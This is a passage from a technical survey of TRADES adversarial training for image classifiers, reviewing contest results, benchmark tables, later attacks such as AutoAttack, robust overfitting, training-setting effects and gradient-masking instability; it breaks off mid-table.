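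The contest had no fixed ε. For each picture, the organisers recorded the smallest straight-line (L2) distance at which any of the five best attacks fooled the model. The model's score was the median of these distances. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), a picture the model misclassified without any attack counted as zero.

The score therefore also depended on natural accuracy. If a network gets 60% of the pictures right, the other 40% count as zero, and the median lies just above the least robust sixth of the pictures it gets right. At 80% natural accuracy, it lies just above the least robust three eighths. A less accurate network had to be more robust on the pictures it got right to earn the same score, and a network that got most pictures wrong scored zero.

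Zhang and colleagues took first place out of 1,995 submissions in the track for robust models. They reported beating the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, though the official score was the median.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a book chapter by the organisers and the winning teams, describes the entries. The winning team trained three networks with TRADES, with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and summed their logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The runner-up also combined three networks, but trained them partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. The third-placed team trained a single network on the smallest perturbations that fooled it.

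The lead of 11.41% doesn't measure the effect of the TRADES loss, because the entries also differed in architecture, number of networks and training data, which Zhang and colleagues had expanded to 550,000 pictures by augmentation. The contest does suggest that adversarial training in general had become more effective than other defences. The winners of a similar contest in 2017 had used denoisers, which try to clean the picture before it is classified. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper by a team from the attack tracks, reports that none of the winning models of 2018 used them.

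Masked gradients are unlikely to explain a good result in such a contest, because the attacks never used the model's gradients. But the result shows only that five attacks, with 1,000 queries per picture, found no smaller change. After the contest, the organisers ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to the three winning defences. Brendel and colleagues report that the defences' advantage over two baseline networks carried over to this test only "to a small extent".

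The winning team also used TRADES to attack, computing adversarial examples on its own TRADES-trained networks and trying them on the target model. The attack won the track for targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce a particular wrong label, and came third in the untargeted track. Rony and Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, also found that adversarial examples transferred better when they came from adversarially trained networks.

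### White-box results on CIFAR-10

For the white-box tests in the 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, using the identity that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Natural error | Boundary error |
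|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, beta = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, beta = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

At beta = 1, TRADES had slightly lower natural and boundary errors than PGD adversarial training. Its robust error was 2.10 points lower, mostly because of the lower natural error. At beta = 6, its boundary error was 11.95 points lower than that of PGD adversarial training and its natural error was 2.38 points higher, so its robust error was 9.57 points lower.

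According to the paper's appendix, the figures for PGD adversarial training come from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own network with this method for another experiment, and it reached 85.49% natural accuracy and 47.66% accuracy under PGD-20. TRADES at beta = 6 had 0.57 points lower natural accuracy and 8.95 points higher robust accuracy than that network.

The TRADES paper also reports results for two older penalties, using the same architecture, batch size and learning rate as for TRADES. A penalty on the gradient of the loss gave 95.34% natural accuracy and no robustness. A penalty on the loss at the perturbed picture, with its true label, gave 85.25% natural accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy. This second method originally used a one-step attack, which left the network with no defence against PGD, so the paper used PGD instead. TRADES at beta = 6 had almost the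 same natural accuracy as the second method, and its robust accuracy was 10.72 points higher. This comparison is more direct evidence for the TRADES loss than the contest result, although later researchers questioned how much of the gain came from the loss and how much from training settings.

Zhang and colleagues tried several other attacks on the beta = 6 network. Its accuracy was 61.06% under one-step FGSM and 56.43% under PGD with 1,000 steps. The 1,000-step attack fooled the network on only 18 more of the 10,000 test pictures than a 20-step attack did. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 81.24%, close to the natural accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, probably because the attack minimises straight-line distance and many of the pictures it produces change some pixel by more than ε allows.

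### Transfer tests and MNIST

Zhang and colleagues also ran black-box tests comparing TRADES at beta = 1 with a network they had trained themselves using PGD. They attacked each defence with PGD-20 examples transferred from an ordinary network and from the other defence.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | PGD adversarial training | TRADES, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.49% | 88.64% |
| Examples from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 87.60% |
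| Examples from the other defence | 66.00% | 70.14% |
| White-box PGD-20 | 47.66% | 49.14% |

TRADES has higher accuracy than PGD adversarial training in every row, but most of its lead in the transfer tests comes from its higher natural accuracy. Examples from the ordinary network lowered accuracy by 1.10 points for PGD adversarial training and 1.04 for TRADES. Examples from the other defence lowered it by 19.49 and 18.50 points. Zhang and colleagues described the TRADES networks as more robust to black-box attacks, but natural accuracy accounts for 3.15 points of their 3.21-point lead in the second row.

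The table also shows that a transfer test can miss much of a network's vulnerability. Even examples from the other defence caused only about half the accuracy loss that white-box PGD-20 did. Examples from the ordinary network caused almost none, which agrees with the contest teams' findings on transfer.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the two methods were almost equal. Under PGD-40, TRADES had 96.07% robust accuracy and Zhang and colleagues' PGD-trained network had 96.01%. Their natural accuracies were 99.48% and 99.36%, respectively. In the transfer tests with the same attack, the two methods differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

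### The public challenge

Zhang and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 network (beta = 6) and their MNIST network, and invited others to attack them. They keep a table of the results with submission dates. These are the main entries, with the accuracy that each attack left:

| Date | Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | PGD-20 (CIFAR-10), PGD-40 (MNIST) | 56.61% | 96.07% |
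| 2019 paper | PGD-1,000 | 56.43% | 95.60% |
| June 2019 | FAB | 53.44% | 93.33% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted | 53.07% | – |
| February 2020 | ODI-PGD | 53.01% | – |
| March 2020 | Square Attack | – | 92.58% |
| September 2020 | EWR-PGD | 52.95% | 92.52% |
| December 2020 | EWR-PGD, second entry | 52.92% | 92.47% |
| August 2021 | ITA | 53.85% | 92.46% |

AutoAttack, which has no date in the table, reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.08%. A new attack can't change a published network's natural error, so the whole drop in robust accuracy adds to the boundary error. On CIFAR-10, the boundary error rose from 28.31% under PGD-20 to 32.00% under the strongest attack.

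FAB lowered TRADES's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.17 points within five months of the paper. All later attacks together lowered it by only another 0.52 points, or 52 images, to 52.92%. The true robust accuracy could still be well below that, since a new kind of attack could find more adversarial examples, but several groups had good reason to look for them and found few.

The result with FAB also doesn't make it a better attack than PGD in general. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, compares attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. With a limit on the largest pixel change, the best version of FAB left the models with an average accuracy of 45.47%, compared with 46.07% for PGD. But on its worst model, FAB was 17.1 points behind the best attack, while PGD was never more than 10.7 points behind.

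Croce and colleagues point out that new attacks are routinely tried on the published networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES, so some attacks may be overfitted to these two defences and less successful on other networks. This repeated testing makes the measured robust accuracy of TRADES more trustworthy, but it may also put TRADES at a slight disadvantage in comparisons with networks that fewer people have attacked.

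### Why PGD overstated the robustness

Croce and Hein tested the same CIFAR-10 network with the separate parts of AutoAttack, and their figures show where PGD fell short.

| Attack on TRADES, beta = 6 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD-1,000 | 56.43% |
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy | 55.28% |
| Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio | 54.04% |
| The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 53.10% |
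| All four attacks of AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Auto-PGD fooled 115 more pictures with 100 steps than PGD did with 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps, which explains why the extra steps in the 2019 paper made so little difference. Changing the loss and targeting specific classes lowered accuracy by another 2.18 points. The remaining attacks in the set fooled only two more pictures.

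On MNIST, the black-box Square Attack was the strongest single attack. It reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 92.97%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 93.58%. Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks outperforming gradient-based ones as a warning sign of gradient masking. The difference is small for TRADES, but it was two percentage points for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 92.8% for TRADES and 88.50% for that network.

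### TRADES beside its contemporaries

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD adversarial training, from 47.04% to 44.04%. It lowered that of TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%, so the lead of TRADES shrank only from 9.39 to 9.04 points. Under AutoAttack, the natural and boundary errors were 12.86% and 43.10% for PGD adversarial training, and 15.08% and 31.84% for TRADES. The comparison slightly favours TRADES because Croce and Hein used the ε from each paper, which was 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for PGD adversarial training.

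Many other defences did far worse. Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks without random components under a limit on the largest pixel change. Five of these had a higher reported robust accuracy than TRADES, between 57% and 69%, but it fell to between 27% and 37% in the tests. All five had natural accuracies of about 90% or more, so they had seemed to be robust with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy would not have revealed the drop, since it still left robust accuracy at 57% to 71%. The version with the other loss, aimed at specific classes, left 38% or less.

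This gap between the two attacks is a useful check on a defence. It was 2.18 points for TRADES, 0.47 for PGD adversarial training and between 20 and 40 for the five networks. The cross-entropy attack therefore overstated the robustness of TRADES slightly more than that of PGD adversarial training, but far less than that of the defences that failed.

Two other networks had reported robust accuracies between 31% and 33% but kept less than 0.3%, and an MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Among defences that draw random numbers at test time, AutoAttack lowered seven of nine reported results by more than ten percentage points.

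Four of the 28 networks had higher robust accuracy than TRADES under AutoAttack, with 59.53%, 56.03%, 54.92% and 53.42%. The first two used additional training data, and the third was pre-trained on other data. The fourth, by Rice and colleagues, used PGD adversarial training without extra data, which made it harder to attribute the whole gain to the TRADES loss.

### A certified result

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound. It proves that the classifier gives every point within the radius of a given input the same label. The bound is the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

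Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no change to the input within a certain radius can change the label. The method estimates the margin from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

In slides from December 2019, Zhang and colleagues listed certifying TRADES by random smoothing as upcoming work. They later reported on their code page a certified robust accuracy of 62.6% at a radius of 2/255, with 78.7% natural accuracy. The best earlier method in their table, by Salman and colleagues (2019), had 1.8 points lower certified accuracy (60.8%) but 3.4 points higher natural accuracy (82.1%). The other methods in the table had certified accuracies of 54.0% or less.

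The certified accuracy of 62.6% is higher than the 52.92% that remained after the attacks on the published CIFAR-10 network, but it is for a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies of the input, and gives no guarantee for the published network.

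## 2020 to 2024: overfitting, training settings and false robustness

In the 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10, TRADES at beta = 6 had 9.57 points more robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training. However, the two networks differed in training length as well as loss. According to Pang and colleagues, both used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while the TRADES code stops after 76. From 2020 on, several groups tried to work out how much of the gain came from the KL penalty and how much from training settings.

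### Robust overfitting and the 76th epoch

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and measured its robust error after every epoch. The robust error on test images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by epoch 200, while the robust error on training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or improves even after a network fits its training data perfectly.

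Robust error rose between the best epoch and the end of training on every dataset tested. It went from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, continuing to train a published network raised its robust error from 62.7% at its best to 85.5%.

TRADES overfits too. The table shows both methods on CIFAR-10, with the boundary errors calculated from the identity.

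| Method and epoch | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, best epoch | 13.9% | 29.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD adversarial training, end | 13.4% | 38.0% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, best epoch | 15.9% | 29.1% | 45.0% |
| TRADES, end | 15.0% | 35.6% | 50.6% |

The increase in robust error comes entirely from the boundary error. Natural error falls slightly, so tracking only natural accuracy would not reveal the problem.

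The robustness of a TRADES network depends on when training stops. When Rice and colleagues ran the code for the full 100 epochs that the 2019 paper describes, the most robust checkpoint came just after the learning-rate cut at epoch 75, where the released code stops. The published network was therefore taken almost exactly at its most robust point, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with a network that had trained for another 100 epochs after its first learning-rate cut.

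Rice and colleagues gave PGD adversarial training the same advantage by keeping its best checkpoint. Its robust error was 42.3% against a PGD-20 attack like the one in the TRADES paper, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Under Rice and colleagues' slightly stronger version of PGD, the robust error was 43.2% for PGD adversarial training and 45.0% for TRADES. Early stopping had reduced the robust error of PGD adversarial training by 8.2 points, which is most of the 2019 gap. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly every improvement on PGD adversarial training published by then.

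Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by looking at the test pictures, which lowers the reported error, but probably not by much. When they chose using 1,000 held-out training pictures instead, on a smaller network, the robust error was 46.9% rather than 46.7%. They also say their network has 28 layers and the same architecture as in the TRADES paper, but that paper lists 34 layers. If anything, a smaller network would make their result more impressive. The bigger weakness is that they tested only with PGD.

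They also tried other remedies. Smoother learning-rate schedules still overfitted, and their best epoch was worse. Wider networks were more robust but overfitted just as clearly. Penalising large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images all reduced overfitting, but none of them beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

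### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Pang and colleagues noticed that Rice and colleagues had also used different settings from the TRADES code. Rice and colleagues set weight decay to 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 and kept batch normalisation in training mode during the search for adversarial examples, while the TRADES code switches to test mode. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, and averages stored over many batches in test mode. Across some twenty published defences, Pang and colleagues found weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, even among methods with the same architecture.

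They then varied these settings on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives natural and AutoAttack accuracy for WRN-34-10, with batch normalisation in training mode throughout.

| Weight decay | PGD adversarial training, natural / robust | TRADES, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% / 46.43% | – |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |

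Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy by 3.47 points for PGD adversarial training and 2.89 points for TRADES, and barely changed natural accuracy. TRADES led by 2.22 points when both methods used 0.0002 and by 1.64 points when both used 0.0005, so weight decay mattered more than the choice of loss. PGD adversarial training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002, so a comparison that ran each method's code as published could rank them wrongly because of weight decay alone.

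A small weight decay lets the network learn faster at first, but robust overfitting also starts earlier. This is only part of the explanation, because a weight decay of 0.0005 was still better when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before the networks with small weight decay had begun to overfit.

Batch normalisation had a smaller effect, mostly on natural accuracy. Switching it to test mode during the search for adversarial examples raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures trained with PGD, and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. TRADES on WRN-34-10 gained 1.44 points of natural accuracy and lost 0.03 points of robust accuracy. The 2019 code therefore had a small advantage in natural accuracy that was unrelated to the KL penalty. Batch size can have a large effect if the learning rate stays fixed. With batches of 512 instead of 128,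 accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 50.17%, and multiplying the learning rate by four raised it to 55.49%.

These findings improved TRADES as well as its rival. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 and changed nothing else in the method. It averaged 53.94% accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs, and a network twice as wide reached 54.39%. Both beat the best method without extra data in the AutoAttack ranking at the time, which had 53.74%. At ε = 8/255, the gain from weight decay was 2.3 points for WRN-34-10 and 3.8 for the wider network.

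### TRADES and PGD adversarial training on equal terms

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to see which choices mattered. They used early stopping for every method, chose checkpoints using held-out images, and set weight decay to 0.0005. Their final test combined Auto-PGD on two losses with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class separately.

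The next table lists their result for WRN-28-10 and those of Pang and colleagues for three other networks, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and batch normalisation in test mode during the search. The figures for those three networks come from AutoAttack.

| Network | PGD adversarial training, natural / robust | TRADES, natural / robust | Robust gain from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.48% / 48.75% | 81.45% / 49.06% | 0.31 |
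| WRN-28-10 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 82.74% / 51.91% | 1.11 |
| WRN-34-10 | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% | 1.87 |
| WRN-34-20 | 87.62% / 53.14% | 86.43% / 54.39% | 1.25 |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy at every size, but by less than two points, far below the original 9.57-point lead. Its natural accuracy is one to two points lower. On WRN-34-10, it has 3.77 points less boundary error and 1.90 points more natural error, so its expected error is lower only if an attacker alters more than about half of the inputs.

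Gowal and colleagues presented their result as contradicting Rice and colleagues, who had found PGD adversarial training to be as good as TRADES or better. The choice of attack explains at least some of the disagreement. Under a PGD-40 attack on the margin between classes, Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 53.87% for PGD adversarial training and 53.85% for TRADES. TRADES's 1.11-point lead appeared only under their stronger set of attacks. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, PGD adversarial training was 0.35 points ahead under PGD-40 but 1.04 points behind under the stronger set.

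Even this small lead is not specific to the KL penalty. Gowal and colleagues trained with PGD at a radius of 9.6/255, tested at 8/255, and got 83.60% natural and 51.81% robust accuracy, about what TRADES achieved. Natural accuracy varied by 1.2 points between identical runs, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. Increasing the training radius can therefore achieve much of what beta does. TRADES did not benefit from a larger radius.

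Weight averaging, another technique that needs little extra compute, keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average at test time. It added 1.41 points to PGD adversarial training, while switching to TRADES added 1.11. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. For their best networks, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a larger size. Without extra data, WRN-34-20 reached 56.86% under AutoAttack, almost four points above the PGD-trained baseline of the same size, but TRADES can account for only part of that gain.

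### Fitting random labels

TRADES and PGD adversarial training differ sharply when the labels are random. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each picture along with its whole epsilon-ball. Both methods reached almost 100% natural and robust accuracy on the training pictures when the labels were correct. TRADES at beta = 6 did so with random labels too, but PGD adversarial training failed to fit them, even after changes to the architecture, optimiser, number of attack steps or attack radius.

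Dong and colleagues explain this by how abruptly the gradient changes during training. Let *L* be the cross-entropy at the clean picture and *J* the cross-entropy at the worst point in its ball. Suppose that moving a picture by a distance *d* changes the gradient of *L* with respect to the weights by at most *Kd*. Then for any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K.$$

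This happens because the worst point depends on the weights. The worst points for θ₁ and θ₂ each lie within ε of the clean picture, so the gradient at each differs from the clean one by at most ε*K*. If θ₁ and θ₂ are very close, the first term on the right is close to zero, but 2ε*K* remains. A tiny weight update can move the worst point from one side of the ball to the other, and the gradient may jump as a result.

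An upper bound shows only that abrupt changes in the gradient are possible. Dong and colleagues tested whether they occur by shifting the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction. The gradient of PGD adversarial training changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and ordinary training changed smoothly. The KL penalty in TRADES also depends on a worst-case point that moves as the weights change, but in the first epochs its gradient is much smaller than that of the clean cross-entropy, so TRADES starts out much like ordinary training. On random labels, natural accuracy rose for about 25 epochs while robust accuracy stayed flat, and the network fit the perturbed pictures only after that.

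They also tested the explanation by adding clean cross-entropy to PGD adversarial training. They gave it all the weight at the start, then gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. This version did converge on random labels.

The experiment shows that the KL penalty does not prevent memorising, but this is no argument for TRADES as a defence, since memorising noise is undesirable in a classifier. Dong and colleagues think memorising causes robust overfitting. They argue that a label of "100% cat" is too confident for some pictures, because the network should be less confident at the worst point in a picture's ball if the picture lies close to another class, and that learning the confident label late in training harms the network's predictions elsewhere. Two observations fit this explanation. Overfitting disappeared when ε was small, and two networks trained from different random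 seeds largely agreed on which training pictures were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Their remedy penalises a network when its predictions differ from the average of its own earlier predictions on the same image. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of plain PGD adversarial training fell from 47.74% at its best epoch to 41.84% at the end. With the remedy, it fell only from 50.59% to 49.62%, and TRADES fell from 49.77% to 49.20%. TRADES therefore lost its usual lead in robust accuracy, though its natural accuracy was 1.5 points higher at the best epoch. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, with 26.30% for PGD adversarial training and 25.27% for TRADES, and the two were level on SVHN.

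### Unstable runs on CIFAR-100

Research up to 2021 compared TRADES with its rival. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces a network that is less robust than it appears. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with beta = 3, batch size 256 and learning rate 0.1, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Here are two runs that differ only in their random seed.

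| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| All of AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher natural accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD-10 than the other network, so most people would have published it. Under AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy is about half the other's. The strongest single attack on it is the gradient-free Square Attack, which suggests gradient masking.

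Li and colleagues count a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 is at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. In the table, the difference is 16.57 points for the unstable run and 0.15 for the regular one. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted the unstable ones:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Beta = 1 | Beta = 3 | Beta = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
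| 0.1 | 256 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 512 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Low beta, small batches and high learning rates raise the risk of instability, and the number of classes seems to matter too. With batches of 256, one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable at beta = 1 and none were at beta = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at beta = 1, all three at beta = 3 and none at beta = 6.

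The learning rate stayed constant in these experiments, which is unusual. When Li and colleagues lowered it at epochs 100 and 150, as most people do, all three CIFAR-100 runs at beta = 1 were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at beta = 3 or the three at beta = 6 was unstable.

### The proposed cause and the remedy

To find out when a run goes wrong, Li and colleagues tracked a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If *g* is the gradient of the loss at the attack's final point *x′*, then

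$$\text{FOSC}=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle .$$

The first term is the largest increase in the loss anywhere in the ball, as estimated from the gradient, and the second is the part of that increase the attack has already achieved. For example, two pixels might have gradient (1, −2), with ε = 8. If the attack has moved them by (8, −8), FOSC is 24 − 24 = 0, and the gradient predicts no further increase within the ball. If it has moved them by (8, 8), FOSC is 24 + 8 = 32, so the gradient still predicts a much higher loss elsewhere in the ball, which the attack has failed to reach.

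In the unstable run studied most closely, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. At about the same time, the gap between accuracy on clean and perturbed training images collapsed. In some epochs it became negative, meaning that the perturbations, which should have made the images harder to classify, made them easier.

Li and colleagues blame the KL penalty for false robustness in TRADES. The search for perturbed inputs pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart, while the weight update pulls them together, and neither step uses the true label in the penalty. They argue that a network can reduce the penalty by making the loss surface so jagged that the ten-step search no longer finds large differences, even though damaging inputs still exist. Logit pairing, a similar method, had failed years earlier because of gradient masking.

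They have some direct evidence for this. During epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy did not. When they replaced the search with ordinary PGD on the true label but kept the KL penalty in the training loss, the instability almost vanished. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.98%, the same as in regular runs, but natural accuracy fell from 53.42% to 50.26%. Gowal and colleagues had tried the same swap on CIFAR-10, where it did not reduce natural accuracy and raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points.

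This explanation does not fit the counts well, however. If the pull between the two predictions were the only cause, the failure should be most common where the KL penalty has the most weight, but it is rarest there. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from a single seed. It is plausible that the search on the KL divergence is necessary for the failure and that a large beta somehow limits it, but the experiments do not show how.

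Some runs recovered on their own, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. At epoch 142 of one such run, accuracy on the clean training images dipped and FOSC fell to almost zero. They suspect that an unusually hard batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region.

Their remedy imitates this. After each epoch, they compute FOSC on the held-out pictures, which costs almost nothing because the attack has already run. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also refuse to keep any checkpoint whose FOSC is too high. These are the averages on CIFAR-100, where the repaired runs use the same seeds as the unstable ones:

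| Runs | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The repaired networks are as robust as the regular ones. The remedy both adds noise and rejects bad checkpoints, and the table does not separate their effects. Rejecting bad checkpoints alone might be enough in runs where the instability starts late. Adversarial weight perturbation, a more general method for smoothing the loss, trains the network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights. Here it made training less stable, with all ten runs unstable at beta = 3, compared with seven without it.

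### Beta = 6 and AutoAttack

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline on problems with many classes. At the usual setting of beta = 6, however, they found only two unstable runs among 50 on CIFAR-100, both with batches of 128, and none in the smaller number of runs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The samples are small, and zero unstable runs out of ten is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four. They also tested only ResNet-18. The network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 is not in question, because years of attacks, including gradient-free ones, have lowered its reported robustness by only a few points.

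AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a TRADES network cannot get a good AutoAttack score through the masking that Li and colleagues describe. Results from PGD alone are less reliable, especially at low beta. The 2019 sweep of beta on CIFAR-10 used only PGD-20, and five of its ten values were below 1, lower than any that Li and colleagues tried. If the trend in their counts continues at these lower values, some of the robust accuracies there are too high.

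Gradient masking can still distort comparisons with TRADES when the final evaluation uses AutoAttack, because people who use TRADES as a baseline usually pick the checkpoint by its PGD accuracy. Masking raises PGD accuracy, so this selection favors epochs in which the network is masked. The AutoAttack score is then accurate for the chosen checkpoint but lower than it needed to be, and any new method tested against that baseline looks better than it should.

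Gradient masking may have inflated the PGD-10 accuracy of TRADES in experiments by Dong and colleagues on SVHN. The TRADES checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy scored 59.50% under that attack and 40.36% under AutoAttack, a drop of 19 points. The drop for PGD adversarial training was 8 points, from 54.51% to 46.61%. Masking is only a suspicion, because Dong and colleagues list no separate score for Square Attack. Their remedy for overfitting appeared to raise the AutoAttack score of TRADES by 11 points, to 51.45%, but a bad baseline may explain part of that gain.

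## 2020 to 2024: explanations of the lost accuracy and changes to the loss

An ordinary wide network gets about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, and the published TRADES network gets 84.92%. Better training settings made TRADES more robust but closed almost none of this ten-point gap. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Pictures from different classes may be so alike that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, there may be too few training pictures, or the loss may impose an unnecessary requirement on the network. More data or a new loss would help only if the task allows a better classifier.

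### Distances between the classes

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both accurate and robust because the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues, including Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, checked whether the same is true of photographs. They measured the distance from each training and test picture to the closest training picture with a different label. The distance is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, is drawn from some of the ImageNet classes.

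| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Two epsilon-balls can overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, and the closest pair of images from different classes is more than three times that distance apart. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of faulty images, such as duplicates with two different labels.

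Their theorem about separated classes then applies, so some classifier labels all these images correctly and is fully robust at the usual ε. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks for some of the datasets to show that a network can represent such a classifier. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. The classes in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the weak features follow normal distributions, which extend without limit.

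The measurement rules out one explanation for these pictures, but it doesn't show that a network could learn the classifier from 50,000 examples. The theorem defines its classifier using the whole region that each class occupies. A new picture of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set but just as far from every cat.

Nearest-neighbour distances also can't reveal uncertain labels, because each photograph in the dataset has one label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that this uncertainty puts an inherent limit on robust accuracy. The Bayes error, which is the natural error of the Bayes classifier, is above zero wherever one input can belong to more than one class. If robustness means being right at every point near an input, no classifier can be robust where the labels are uncertain. How much of CIFAR-10 this affects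 depends on how ambiguous its pictures are.

### Good results on training pictures only

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the next question is why training doesn't find it. Yang and colleagues compared the same networks on training and test images. Their results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at beta = 6 are below, with the robust accuracy on training images calculated from the gap they report.

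| | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
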